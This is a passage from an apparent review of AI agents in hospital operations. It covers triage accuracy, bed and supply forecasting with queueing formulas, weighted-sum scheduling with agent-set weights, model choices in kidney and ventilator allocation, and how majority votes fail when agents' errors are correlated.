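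The results of a systematic review by Ashour (2026) seem more favourable. It covers 27 studies from 2010 to 2025 on AI prediction models and remote triage. In four studies of adults, the pooled area under the curve (AUC) for predicting critical illness or deterioration was 0.874. This means the model would give a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 87% of the time.

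A high AUC does not show how well a tool will perform at the cut-off a hospital chooses. *TriAgent*'s classifier had an AUC of 0.92, but by the estimate above, about six in seven of its alarms would be false. Ashour makes a similar point and roughly projects that, per 10,000 visits, AI help might prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and add 45 to 120 false escalations. Many departments might accept that trade-off, but the projection rests on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and no hospital has observed it.

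### What researchers have retested on newer models

Language models change quickly, so older failures may no longer hold, and only some of these results have been retested. Janiszewski and colleagues reran two earlier triage methods, one of them first tested on GPT-3, using GPT-5.2 on their 50 scenarios. The older methods scored 70% on a four-level scale and 58% on the ESI. GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model, also made the errors on the records test, including the missed level 1 patients, though it was working without vital signs. A better general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to fix triage by itself.

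The evidence on panels and queues comes from older, smaller models. Aljohani and colleagues tried panels only with Qwen2.5-7B, and Pokharel and colleagues used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may contradict themselves less often and may take on a role without losing accuracy. Researchers could repeat the panel test fairly simply by giving the same patients and measurements to one current model alone and to a panel of several copies of it.

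## Forecasting demand for beds, staff and supplies

Besides triaging current patients, a hospital has to prepare for future ones, because it can take hours to free a bed and days or weeks to find extra nurses or restock a medicine.

A forecasting agent receives records of past arrivals and lengths of stay, current stocks of supplies, and signals of disease in the community, such as reported cases, wastewater tests and school calendars. It estimates how many patients to expect and the beds, staff and supplies they will need, ideally with a range for each estimate. Bed managers can use the forecast to plan the next shift, pharmacists to place orders, and public health officials to prepare for an outbreak. In a multi-agent system, the forecast also goes to the allocation agent, which proposes which patient gets each bed.

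### Which model makes the forecast

A forecasting agent often combines a statistical model, which calculates the numbers, with a language model, which plans the work, explains the result or passes it on. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of this kind for more than 50 infectious diseases. Its language model plans the steps and calls the tools. The software tests more than 30 numerical models on the most recent weeks of data and forecasts with the one that has the smallest error.

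If a disease has too little history for that, the language model sets the risk level itself from official reports. Both methods assign one of the same four labels, from OK to CRITICAL. The platform's written reports differ by method, but an agent that received only the label could not tell whether it came from a calculated forecast or a language model's judgment.

A language model can also make the forecast directly, though it is not obviously good at this. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) tested one on 60 Pennsylvania counties, giving it the last eight weeks of COVID-19 hospitalisation figures for each and asking for the next week's. In the counties with the fewest patients, the model was off by 25.4% on average, whereas repeating the previous week's figure was off by 23.8%. In the busiest counties, its error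 was 19.6%, against 15.5% for exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent weeks more weight.

The paper concludes that language models are more useful for feeding signals, such as expected ventilator use, into a statistical model. This hybrid was more accurate than the same type of statistical model using the raw signals. But in all three groups of counties it was less accurate than repeating last week's figure, so the case for it seems weak. The target was a 14-day average, which changes slowly and makes last week's figure hard to beat. No method consistently predicted a change before it began, which is when a hospital most needs a forecast.

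### How many beds patients will fill

A basic bed forecast needs only admissions and lengths of stay. Akbari-Moghaddam, Down and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using M_t/G_t/∞ Queueing Models*, applied one to five neonatal intensive care units in Calgary, Canada. Their infinite-server model assumes that every patient gets a bed immediately, so it estimates how many beds patients need, even if the hospital has fewer:

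ρ(t) = Σ λ(t − u) × P(S > u), summed over u = 0, 1, 2, …

Here ρ(t) is the expected number of occupied beds on day t, λ(t − u) is the expected number of admissions u days earlier, and P(S > u) is the chance that a patient stays longer than u days.

Suppose a ward expects 3 admissions a day, and half of its patients stay two days and half stay three. On any day, the ward has on average 3 patients admitted that day, 3 from the day before and 1.5 from the day before that, for a total of 7.5. When admissions are steady, this sum equals admissions per day times average stay, or 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. When admissions vary, the day-by-day sum is more useful. If the ward expects 6 admissions on one day and 3 on every other day, expected occupancy is 10.5 on that day and the next, then 9, then 7.5 again.

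Actual occupancy will vary around this average. If patients arrive independently and their stays do not affect one another, the number of occupied beds, L, follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of needing more than B beds is then:

P(L > B) = 1 − Σ e^(−ρ) ρ^k / k!, summed over k = 0 to B

With a mean demand of 7.5 beds and 10 available, the ward would be short of beds on about 14% of days, or roughly one day in seven, even though it has 2.5 more than it needs on average. The risk could be higher in an outbreak, because infections spread from person to person and patients arrive in clusters.

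Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues found the same problem in the Calgary records from 2016 to 2023. For one unit, a rule based on average occupancy gave 14 beds. With that number, demand would have exceeded capacity on more than 23% of days, but the unit would have been less than 70% full on about 32% of days. Holding the daily risk of a shortage to 5% would have required 20 beds, with average occupancy of only 58%.

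### Why the next agent needs the range

The 14% figure holds only if the forecast mean is right. If patients stay three days on average instead of 2.5, mean demand is 9 beds and the chance of needing more than 10 rises to about 29%.

| Mean demand | Chance of needing more than 10 beds | Beds needed to keep the risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 10 |
| 7.5 | 14% | 12 |
| 9 | 29% | 14 |

If the forecasting agent passes on only the figure 7.5, the allocation agent cannot allow for the possibility that the risk is twice as high. It might lend another ward a bed that the first ward turns out to need. Even a correct average is misleading on its own. If means of 6 and 9 are equally likely, the average is still 7.5, but the chance of a shortage is about 17%.

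The same goes for supplies. If each patient uses four bags of fluid a day, a stock of 120 bags lasts four days with 7.5 patients but only three and a third days with 9. With 9 patients, a hospital expecting a delivery at the end of the fourth day would run out before it arrived.

Some systems drop this information. *EpiGuard*'s rule for setting the risk level compares the latest figure and a single predicted value with past records, and ignores the range around the prediction. A range can also be too narrow. In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), an epidemic forecasting model gave ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes but contained about 68%. Forecasts with wider ranges still tended to have larger errors, so an agent could use the ranges to decide which forecasts to escalate to a human, but should not treat them as true 95% limits.

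### When allocation changes the data

A demand forecast can change how many patients a hospital admits. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a paper on forecasts that influence what they predict, gives the example of a traffic forecast, which can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road where it predicts a jam. Similarly, a hospital that expects a surge may postpone operations and send patients elsewhere. Its beds then stay free, the forecast looks too high, and a model retrained on those records may predict too little demand the next time.

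A forecast can also make itself look correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model's training data depend on decisions made from its earlier predictions. Suppose a clinic needs 10 courses of a medicine a day but receives only 200 for a 30-day month. It runs out after 20 days and records 200 courses used, although it needed 300. If the next forecast relies on recorded use, the clinic will get 200 again. Dividing use by the number of days the medicine was in stock gives the true rate of 10 a day. This correction matters most where shortages are common, and a later section covers medicine distribution in Sierra Leone.

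The Calgary neonatal units show how large the distortion can be. One unit, with 39 beds, often transferred babies to three others when it was crowded. Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues reassigned those admissions to the original unit and estimated that it would need 83 beds to keep the daily risk of a shortage at 5%. A forecasting agent trained on the unadjusted records would underestimate demand at the crowded unit and overestimate it at the others.

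The infinite-server formula takes as input the admissions that would have happened without a shortage, so a hospital has to record transfers, refused requests and days without stock. It should also save each forecast along with what staff did in response, so that analysts can later tell a bad forecast from a surge that the hospital avoided.

### A proposed team for epidemics

*AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that uses AI agents for outbreak surveillance, risk evaluation, early warning and decision support. The paper illustrates it with an invented outbreak. A surveillance agent links social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry to an unidentified virus in local wastewater. A risk agent then calculates that each infected person could soon be infecting more than 2.5 others, and a warning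 agent drafts alerts for humans to check. A decision-support agent suggests closing the live poultry markets, moving antiviral drugs from a neighbouring province and screening travellers for fever.

The article does not test the framework. The evidence it cites that AI gives earlier warnings comes from separate tools, not from a team like the one in the framework. In one cited study, for example, machine learning gave warnings about five days earlier than fixed thresholds did.

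Yang and colleagues also warn of "circular reporting", in which agents amplify their own signals. For instance, if the news reported an agent's alert, the surveillance agent might count the coverage as new evidence. They recommend running such a system alongside the existing one without releasing its alerts, so that researchers can compare its forecasts with what happens.

### How accurate agent-run forecasts have been

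Three projects have tested either agent systems or forecasting programs written by a language model against established methods. Besides *EpiGuard*, *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-agent system that forecasts cases of hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The first agent turns school calendars, weather and disease reports into a score for how fast the infection is likely to spread. The second combines that score with past case counts to predict the next week's cases.

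In the third project, a language model writes the program that makes the forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates many versions of a program, scores them and develops the best ones further.

All the results below are retrospective. Lower is better, but the rows use different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

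| System | What it forecast | Error | Best competing method in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Weekly hospital visits in Lishui, China | 4.12 visits | 3.97 |
| Chae and colleagues | Weekly hospital admissions in Hong Kong | 3.49 admissions | 3.49 |
| Wei and colleagues | Share of positive tests for respiratory infections in China | 1.38 (scaled error) | 1.54 |
| Wei and colleagues | Reported cases of ten diseases in the US | 0.90 (scaled error) | 1.09 |
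| Aygün and colleagues | COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US | 26 (weighted interval score) | 29 |

Scaled error typically divides a forecast's error by that of a simple rule, such as repeating the last value. The weighted interval score also reflects whether the forecast's ranges were too narrow or too wide.

*EpiGuard*'s advantage seems to come mostly from the numerical models. Used on its own, a model called Toto 2.0 scored 1.34 on the Chinese data, slightly better than the whole platform. Another, Moirai 2.0, scored 0.92 on the US data, compared with the platform's 0.90. Automatic selection is still useful, because a health agency might not know in advance which model will suit its data.

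The two-agent system's average error in Lishui was large for a hospital that saw only 5.3 such patients a week. Its forecast ranges were more useful. In Hong Kong, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 88%, compared with 40% or less for the two standard methods that matched its average error. These results come from the best of three language models in each place, Qwen3-235B in Lishui and GPT-5.1 in Hong Kong. A hospital would have to choose a model before knowing which would perform best there.

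Chae and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the first agent raised the error in Lishui from 4.12 to 4.62. Keeping that agent but removing its school calendar raised the error to 6.70. In this test, an agent missing an important input was worse than no agent, even though its prompt included an instruction to lower its confidence when evidence was missing.

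Testing on past data can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model may have seen the outcomes during training. Chae's team gave its agents only information available before each forecast, but the models could still have learned about 2024 in training. Google's program may have had a different advantage, because official figures often change as late reports come in. Its test used data available on May 1, 2025, whereas the competing teams had submitted their forecasts week by week. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) addresses this problem and cites a newer, prospective test of forecasting with a similar program-writing method.

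Real-time competitions avoid both problems. In FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams submit weekly forecasts of influenza admissions before the outcomes are known. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, which is not an agent, ranked first of 36 on total error in the 2024–25 season but 11th on a relative score. The model had needed corrections over two earlier seasons.

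Some agent studies don't measure forecast error. *EpidemIQs* (Samaei and Sahneh, 2025) reports a 79% average success rate for agents that build epidemic models and write up the results, but that rate is weak evidence of how well those models would predict admissions.

### From a forecast to a decision

None of these tests follows a team of agents from a forecast to the allocation of beds, staff or supplies, and no such test seems to have been published. The closest is *EpiWorld*, in which a language model chooses public health measures, such as masks and testing, after a forecasting model predicts their effects. On US data from the Omicron wave, its choices cut predicted hospitalisations by 59% compared with the measures actually taken, against 37.5% for the best competing method. But the same forecasting model guided the choices and calculated their benefit, which could not be checked in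 an independent simulator. Memon and colleagues did run that check for a separate, simulated COVID-19 epidemic, where the reduction was 25.5%, slightly more than the 22% their own model had predicted.

*Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) presents a method that predicts which emergency patients will need admission and when, then requests beds in advance for the group as a whole. In a simulation based on one hospital's data, the method cut the time admitted patients waited for a bed by 30–70%, and the prepared beds stood empty only briefly on average. The paper does not describe a team of language-model agents.

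Researchers could test the whole chain in a simulator before trying it in a hospital. *EDSim* (Wu, Ledingham and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Canadian emergency department, using language-model agents as the patients, nurses and physicians, and lets managers change the number of beds or staff. It currently generates arrivals from historical averages, so testing the chain would require adding a forecasting agent and surges in arrivals that the agent might fail to predict.

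## Dividing scarce resources among patients and services

Software usually treats allocation as an optimisation problem, searching for the plan that scores best on several aims while obeying fixed rules, such as one patient to a bed. The aims conflict, so the result depends on the weight someone has assigned to each. Some researchers now ask language-model agents to set those weights or to choose between patients directly.

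### How a weighted sum picks a plan

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an outpatient clinic where one doctor sees seven patients in a 300-minute session. The appointments take 291 minutes in total, and the software assigns each patient to one of ten half-hour slots. It must keep the patients in order, put no more than one in a slot, and give nobody a slot earlier than they can accept. These constraints allow 120 schedules.

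The clinic wants short waits for patients, little idle time for the doctor and little overtime. A weighted sum combines these aims into one score, and the schedule with the lowest score wins:

score = w₁ × (waiting / 120) + w₂ × (idle time / 60) + w₃ × (overtime / 60)

The times are totals in minutes, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1. Waiting time has a larger divisor because it is summed over seven patients. In one test, agents produced average weights of 0.405 for waiting, 0.178 for idle time and 0.418 for overtime.

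Only five combinations of waiting, idle time and overtime are worth considering, because for every other schedule, one of these five is at least as good on every aim.

| Waiting | Idle time | Overtime | Score at the average weights | Worst score over the agents' range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 38 | 29 | 0.389 | 0.429 |
| 23 | 25 | 16 | 0.263 | 0.283 |
| 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
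| 72 | 8 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.351 |
| 86 | 0 | 0 | 0.290 | 0.397 |

The third schedule has the best score, 0.405 × 50/120 + 0.178 × 15/60 + 0.418 × 6/60 ≈ 0.255. Compared with the second, it makes patients wait 27 minutes longer in total but saves the doctor 10 minutes of idle time and 10 minutes of overtime. No measurement can show that this trade-off is right, because the formula counts one minute of the doctor's overtime as much as about two minutes of a patient's waiting, which is a judgment about whose time matters more.

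Part of that judgment is in the formula's divisors, where a manager is less likely to look for it. If the formula divided waiting time by 60, as it does the other two times, the second schedule would rank first with the same weights.

The result is also sensitive to the weight on waiting. The second and third schedules tie when that weight is about 0.426, regardless of how the rest is split between idle time and overtime. The agents' average weight on waiting was 0.405, and the middle 90% of their weights ran from 0.316 to 0.554. One way to guard against this uncertainty is robust optimisation, which judges each schedule by its worst score over the whole range of plausible weights. By that test the second schedule is better, with a worst score of 0.283 compared with 0.296 for the third (lower is better). The second schedule scores 3.18% worse than the third at the average weights, but its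 worst score is 4.37% better.

The agents that set the weights had read about a clinic running late, and they gave overtime the largest weight. Yet guarding against uncertainty in those weights led to the schedule with 10 minutes more overtime. The example also holds appointment lengths fixed, so uncertain demand would make the problem harder.

### Asking agents to rate the aims

Managers often set such weights informally and then leave them unchanged. Asking patients, doctors and administrators is slow and hard to repeat, so having AI agents answer in their place is appealing. In October 2026 Boresta and colleagues proposed LLM-PADA, a method for checking whether weights from a team of agents are reliable enough to use.

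The three agents represented intake (the patients' side), the provider and the scheduler, and all ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Each agent rated the three aims from 1 to 9 for ten invented clinics, each in three scenarios: ordinary conditions, long waits and high overtime. Each also rated the aims without a clinic description. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one setup they saw only one another's scores, and in another they also exchanged short reasons and objections. A third setup used no language model and moved each agent's scores 35% of the way towards the group average in each round.

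The researchers then checked whether each agent still gave its own concern, such as waiting for the intake agent, more weight than the other two agents did. They made 12 comparisons, one for each of the three agents in each of the four conditions.

| Stage | Clear role difference | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
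| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With no clinic description, for example, the intake agent's weight on waiting began 0.142 above the other agents' weight and ended 0.030 below it after the agents exchanged scores. This happened even though the prompts told the agents to remain faithful to their roles and not to move merely to reach consensus. Plain averaging necessarily kept all 12 differences, because it brings scores closer together without changing their order. Its perfect result is therefore not evidence of good judgment, although it did avoid reversals like the intake agent's.

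Discussion also made the agents less responsive to conditions in the clinic. News of high overtime raised the overtime rating by an average of 2.5 points before discussion. After discussion, it raised the rating by 1.0 point among agents that only exchanged scores and 1.3 points among those that also argued.

The agents did not reliably converge, so their behavior is hard to excuse as ordinary compromise. In the high-overtime condition, their weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before. This may be because the agents reacted more to one another than to conditions in the clinic. In the later rounds, 96% of valid turns cited another agent's argument, while only 9% of turns in the long-wait condition cited the waiting time.

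Discussion had a large effect on the schedule. For an ordinary session, the average weights before discussion led to the schedule in the last row of the table, with 86 minutes of waiting and no idle time or overtime. After either kind of discussion, the average weights led to the schedule in the second row, with 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. A clinic could reasonably prefer either schedule, but the choice should not depend on whether its software agents held a discussion first.

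### Asking agents to choose between plans

Weights are hard to state as numbers, so a second test inferred them from choices. It used eleven ways of running a minor injuries unit, a separate service within an emergency department for less urgent patients. Opening the unit for longer shortens waits but ties up staff. Agents representing patients, physicians and operations saw two options at a time, each with its average wait and weekly opening hours, and chose one. Every pair appeared in both orders. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

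The agents' choices depended largely on which option came first. The 9B agents picked the same option in both orders for only 19–26% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The 27B agents did so for 35% of pairs in the patient role, 29% in the physician role and 61% in the operations role.

Boresta and colleagues then tried to predict the choices on new pairs, once from presentation order alone and once with the waits and opening hours added. Adding these clearly improved the predictions in only two of the six combinations of model and role, the 27B model as patient agent and as operations agent. In some extra pairs, one option was better on both wait and opening hours. The larger model always chose it, but the smaller one failed to choose it in six of 30 comparisons, all with the better option presented second.

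An ordinary consistency check would not have exposed the problem, because the agents gave the same answer 75–90% of the time when the researchers repeated a question in the same order. A model that builds a queue by comparing patients two at a time, as described earlier, also needs to be asked about each pair in both orders.

The inferred weights affect staffing. For the 27B patient agent, the average weight selected a unit open 74 hours a week, with a mean wait of 87.8 minutes. The robust method selected one open 18 fewer hours a week (56), with a mean wait about one minute longer (88.9). The two methods gave different results in five of the six cases here and in 10 of 16 in the outpatient clinic.

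Robust optimisation cannot compensate for uninformative weights. For two of the 9B agents, the plausible weight on waiting ranged from 0 to 1, so the method returned the same plan for both, regardless of their roles.

All of these models are small by current standards. The 27B model was less affected by order than the 9B one, so a leading model might do considerably better. A more basic limitation is that no people answered the same questions, so even the clear role differences before discussion might not match what patients, doctors or schedulers want.

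### Coordination learned by trial and error

Agents can also coordinate without language. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) gave each hospital department a small neural network and trained the networks together in a simulator using reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards.

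Each agent receives five numbers about its own department, including how full it is and how many patients are waiting. It decides how much to speed up discharges (by up to 15%) and what share of incoming patients to admit (from none to all). Neighbouring departments also receive a running average of its recent decisions. The paper calls this negotiation, but the agents exchange no reasons, so the emergency department's agent cannot explain that a patient is getting worse.

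The researchers based arrival rates, lengths of stay and transfers on about 60,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database used in many of the triage studies. They then raised demand by 25% and simulated the hospital for 4,000 hours. The trained agents could either always take the action they rated highest or choose with some randomness.

| Method | Total patient delay (hours) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 117,478 |
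| Simple threshold rules for speeding up discharge | 43,149 |
| Independent agents, some randomness | 2,790 ± 643 |
| Independent agents, always the top-rated action | 463,039 ± 243,696 |
| Cooperating agents, some randomness | 2,081 ± 572 |
| Cooperating agents, always the top-rated action | 3,974 ± 481 |

The 56-fold reduction in delay that the paper highlights is relative to a hospital that never reacts to a surge. Independent agents with the same powers are a fairer comparison. When both kinds of agent acted with some randomness, cooperation cut delay by about a quarter, which is a small gain given how much results varied between runs. The clearer benefit of cooperation was stability, because only the independent agents failed badly without randomness.

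Admission control appears to be the main source of the gain, based on tests that removed one part of the system at a time. In a separate set of runs, the full system had a delay of 2,835 hours. Without messages between neighbours, the delay was 3,025 hours, a small difference given standard deviations of around 900. Without admission control, it was 226,231 hours.

That finding calls for caution, because any department can shorten its queue by admitting fewer people. Zhang and colleagues report the delay inside the simulated hospital, but not how many patients the agents held back or what happened to them. The researchers did block transfers that had no precedent in the hospital's records. However, removing this safeguard slightly lowered the rate of premature discharge from intensive care, from 0.211% to 0.190%, so it is unclear how much it protected patients.

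Learned coordination also depends on a value judgment, because the researchers had to write the reward by hand. A department loses 1 point for each waiting patient. The penalty for the risk of discharging patients too early is 1.5 × (e^(2α) − 1), where α is the speed-up. At the maximum speed-up of 15%, this penalty is 0.52 points, so the risk from the fastest permitted discharge counts about half as much as one more person in the queue. Staff costs carry a separate penalty. A clinician might well disagree with these numbers, and changing them would require retraining the agents.

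Trained networks learn to act on the weights they are given, and a simulator can measure the resulting delays. Language-model agents can propose and explain the weights, but no simulator can test whether the weights are right. A later section covers a simulation in which an audit agent checks agents that share bed decisions.

In a third design, *MedScrubCrew* (Ruiz Mejia and Rawat, 2025), language-model agents score how well patients and providers suit each other, but a stable-matching algorithm makes the assignments. Patients apply to providers in order of preference, and each provider keeps the applicant it ranks highest so far. At the end, no patient and provider would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The matching step follows fixed rules, but its fairness depends on how providers rank patients. The researchers have tested the system only in simulation.

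### Rival principles for scarce treatment

Poorly chosen weights make people lose some time in the clinic, but they can lead to a death when the resource is a ventilator or a kidney. Ethicists have long disagreed about how to choose who receives these resources. Three principles come up repeatedly: do the most good, help the worst-off first, or give everyone an equal chance.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, illustrate the most-benefit and worst-off-first principles with one ventilator and two patients. Without the ventilator, the weaker patient has a 20% chance of surviving and the stronger one has a 50% chance. The ventilator multiplies either chance by 1.6. The most-benefit principle favours the stronger patient, because treating that patient yields 1.0 expected survivors (0.2 + 0.8) rather than 0.82 (0.32 + 0.5). Putting the worst-off first favours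 the weaker patient, because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 20% to 32%. Giving both patients an equal chance of getting the ventilator would mean drawing lots.

The conflict arises because the ventilator helps the stronger patient more. If it raised the weaker patient's chance of survival from 20% to 60% and the stronger patient's from 50% to 80%, the first two principles would favor the same patient. Accurate estimates of each patient's chances with and without treatment can therefore settle some apparent moral disputes.

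A hospital that aims to do the most good must still define what that means. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* distinguishes saving the most lives from saving the most years of life. Another option is to count quality-adjusted life years. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* explains that this measure multiplies years of life by a factor between 0 for death and 1 for full health. Ten years at a quality of 0.5 therefore count the same as five years in full health, which can put disabled or chronically ill patients at a disadvantage.

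The principle of equal chances can also be interpreted in different ways. *Emergency department triage* associates it with serving people in order of arrival, although this favours whoever can reach the hospital fastest. *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* restricts equal treatment to patients with a similar prognosis, as a tie-breaker. Some pandemic plans add a fourth principle, usefulness to others, for example to justify vaccinating nurses early. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* regards this fourth principle as problematic for transplants, because all people have equal moral worth.

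Hospitals tend to change their allocation principles as shortages worsen. Echenique and colleagues describe a shift from giving the worst-off greater priority in normal times to seeking the most benefit in a crisis. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for instance, aimed to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic.

An agent would need an explicit rule for that switch, and a careless rule can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital declares a crisis whenever welfare is below 40%. In a crisis, it seeks the most benefit and measures welfare by average survival. Otherwise, it puts the worst-off first and measures welfare by the lowest survival chance. If it treats the ventilator case as a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, and average survival is 50%, which is too high to count as a crisis. If it treats the case as normal, it helps the weaker patient, and the lowest survival chance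 is 32%, which is low enough to count as a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues solve this by giving the worst-off more priority as welfare rises, and by requiring that the welfare level used to make a decision match the level that results from it. A hospital could also define a crisis by something the decision cannot change, such as the number of ventilators free at the start of the shift.

Putting a principle in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 debates in which two agents divided intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight invented patients. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both older open models. One agent received an ethical principle and texts explaining it. The other received either no principle or instructions to favour some demographic groups regardless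 of medical need.

Against an opponent with no principle, an agent told to favour disadvantaged patients scored higher on expected survival than an agent told to maximise benefit (5.54 to 5.17). It also scored higher than an agent told to put the worst-off first on that agent's own measure, the share of needs met for the worst-served patient (0.743 to 0.668).

Chaki and colleagues nevertheless argue that discussion can produce a fairer joint allocation than either agent's own, and that debate partly corrects a biased agent. Their results support this only weakly, because the study scored the two agents' final proposals separately. Against a biased opponent, the agent meant to protect the worst-off served its worst-served patient less well, scoring 0.593, while the biased agent scored just 0.061. A hospital would still need a rule for choosing between two such different proposals.

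### Whom models choose, and whom people choose

Models do not reliably apply a stated principle, so how they choose without one matters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. Each scenario had one kidney and two patients who differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependants. The nine models, all from 2024 or 2025, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

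Models usually agreed with most people when one patient was better placed on every trait, or when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They diverged from people when traits conflicted. In a comparison with 289 people across eight patient profiles, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite. People generally favoured the younger patient but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

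People seemed to let a large disadvantage on one trait outweigh an advantage on another. These models acted as if they were using a weighted sum in which one trait had nearly all the weight, so the others could only break ties.

In transplant cases that researchers had designed to divide people, most models often disagreed with the majority of people. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. The models' answers also didn't reflect how contested the choices were. Across 14 scenarios, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the most common human answer, while only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from each of the models compared differed from that model's own most common answer. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models rarely did.

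*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the reverse. In its scenarios, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use that might have contributed to the illness. Participants could choose either patient or decide at random. People chose the patient without that history 67.6% of the time. Models set to reason at length chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose at random. The study covered 12 models in 19 configurations, including several models newer than those in the other kidney study.

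The models held patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated allocating a kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. The models also excused patients who could not have known the risks, while such ignorance made little difference to people's judgments.

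Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option did not explain the contrast with the kidney study. They attribute the contrast to the scenario. Their two patients were otherwise identical, and the medical effects of the behaviour were equalised, so only blame could be a reason to choose between them. In the kidney study, drinking might also have suggested a worse outcome. The newer models in the later study may also have contributed to the contrast.

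Public opinion can be unfair, and there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect treatment, so the people's answers are not a reliable standard for judging the models. Many ethicists might prefer the models' answer. But a small change in the case can switch a model from ranking patients to drawing lots, and a hospital that had tested only one kind of case would not expect this. Writing a policy on past behaviour would be safer than leaving the question to a model.

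Newer models do not always match people's views more closely. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-medical test in which people and models judged whether shares of a pirate treasure were acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched individual people's answers 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the much smaller Phi-4-14B.

Training on 3,960 human choices raised Qwen-3-14B's agreement with people's kidney allocation decisions from 58.0% to 76.7%. But Dickerson and colleagues found that in most cases where the trained models chose to flip a coin, the person had chosen a patient. A decision tree trained on the same data reached 77.6% agreement, and a hospital committee can read its rules line by line.

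### Could agents make the trade-offs explicit and repeatable?

Hospitals already make these trade-offs, often under pressure and without recording the reasons. A charge nurse at night, for example, may have to decide which patient gets the last bed. Agents could, in principle, use weights for competing needs that are stated before a shortage, applied the same way every night and updated when conditions change. Patients and staff could then see the weights and object to them.

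That proposal is explicit mostly because it uses a formula. A weighted sum shows its weights and divisors whether agents or a committee chose them. Agents add speed and can respond to changing conditions, and the outpatient test gives some support for this. Before discussion, the agents had distinct priorities and adjusted them sensibly when waits or overtime rose. Discussion made their priorities less distinct and their adjustments less sensible. A hospital that wanted to use such agents would do better to collect each one's ratings separately and average them with a formula, at least with models like these.

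Repeatability is less valuable than it seems, because a model can be consistently wrong, whether it is allocating kidneys or ordering a triage queue. A fixed rule treats similar cases alike, but if the rule is wrong, it causes the same mistake throughout the hospital, whereas different clinicians might err in different directions. The models' near-unanimous kidney choices would also make a disputed decision look settled to anyone who read only the recommendation.

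Small problems may not need weights. In the clinic example, the software could cut 120 schedules to five before any agent had rated anything, and a manager could choose from those five. A whole hospital has far too many possible plans for that, so it will probably need weights. Boresta and colleagues say the next step is to ask agents and the people they are meant to represent the same questions, then compare both their stated weights and the decisions that follow.

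## Errors that arise when agents work together

A team of agents can be either more accurate or less accurate than its members. Much depends on whether the members make the same mistakes and whether one agent's mistake reaches the others.

### How much a vote can add

Suppose three agents each judge whether a patient is critical, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority wins. If their errors are independent, all three are right for 51.2% of patients (0.8³), and exactly two are right for another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the agents all err on the same patients, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

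The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when agents' errors are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average agent, though never more than twice as often. For example, suppose three agents each make 20 mistakes per 100 patients, and whenever one errs, exactly one other errs on the same patient. The 60 mistakes then fall in pairs on 30 patients, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, while each agent alone is right 80% of the time.

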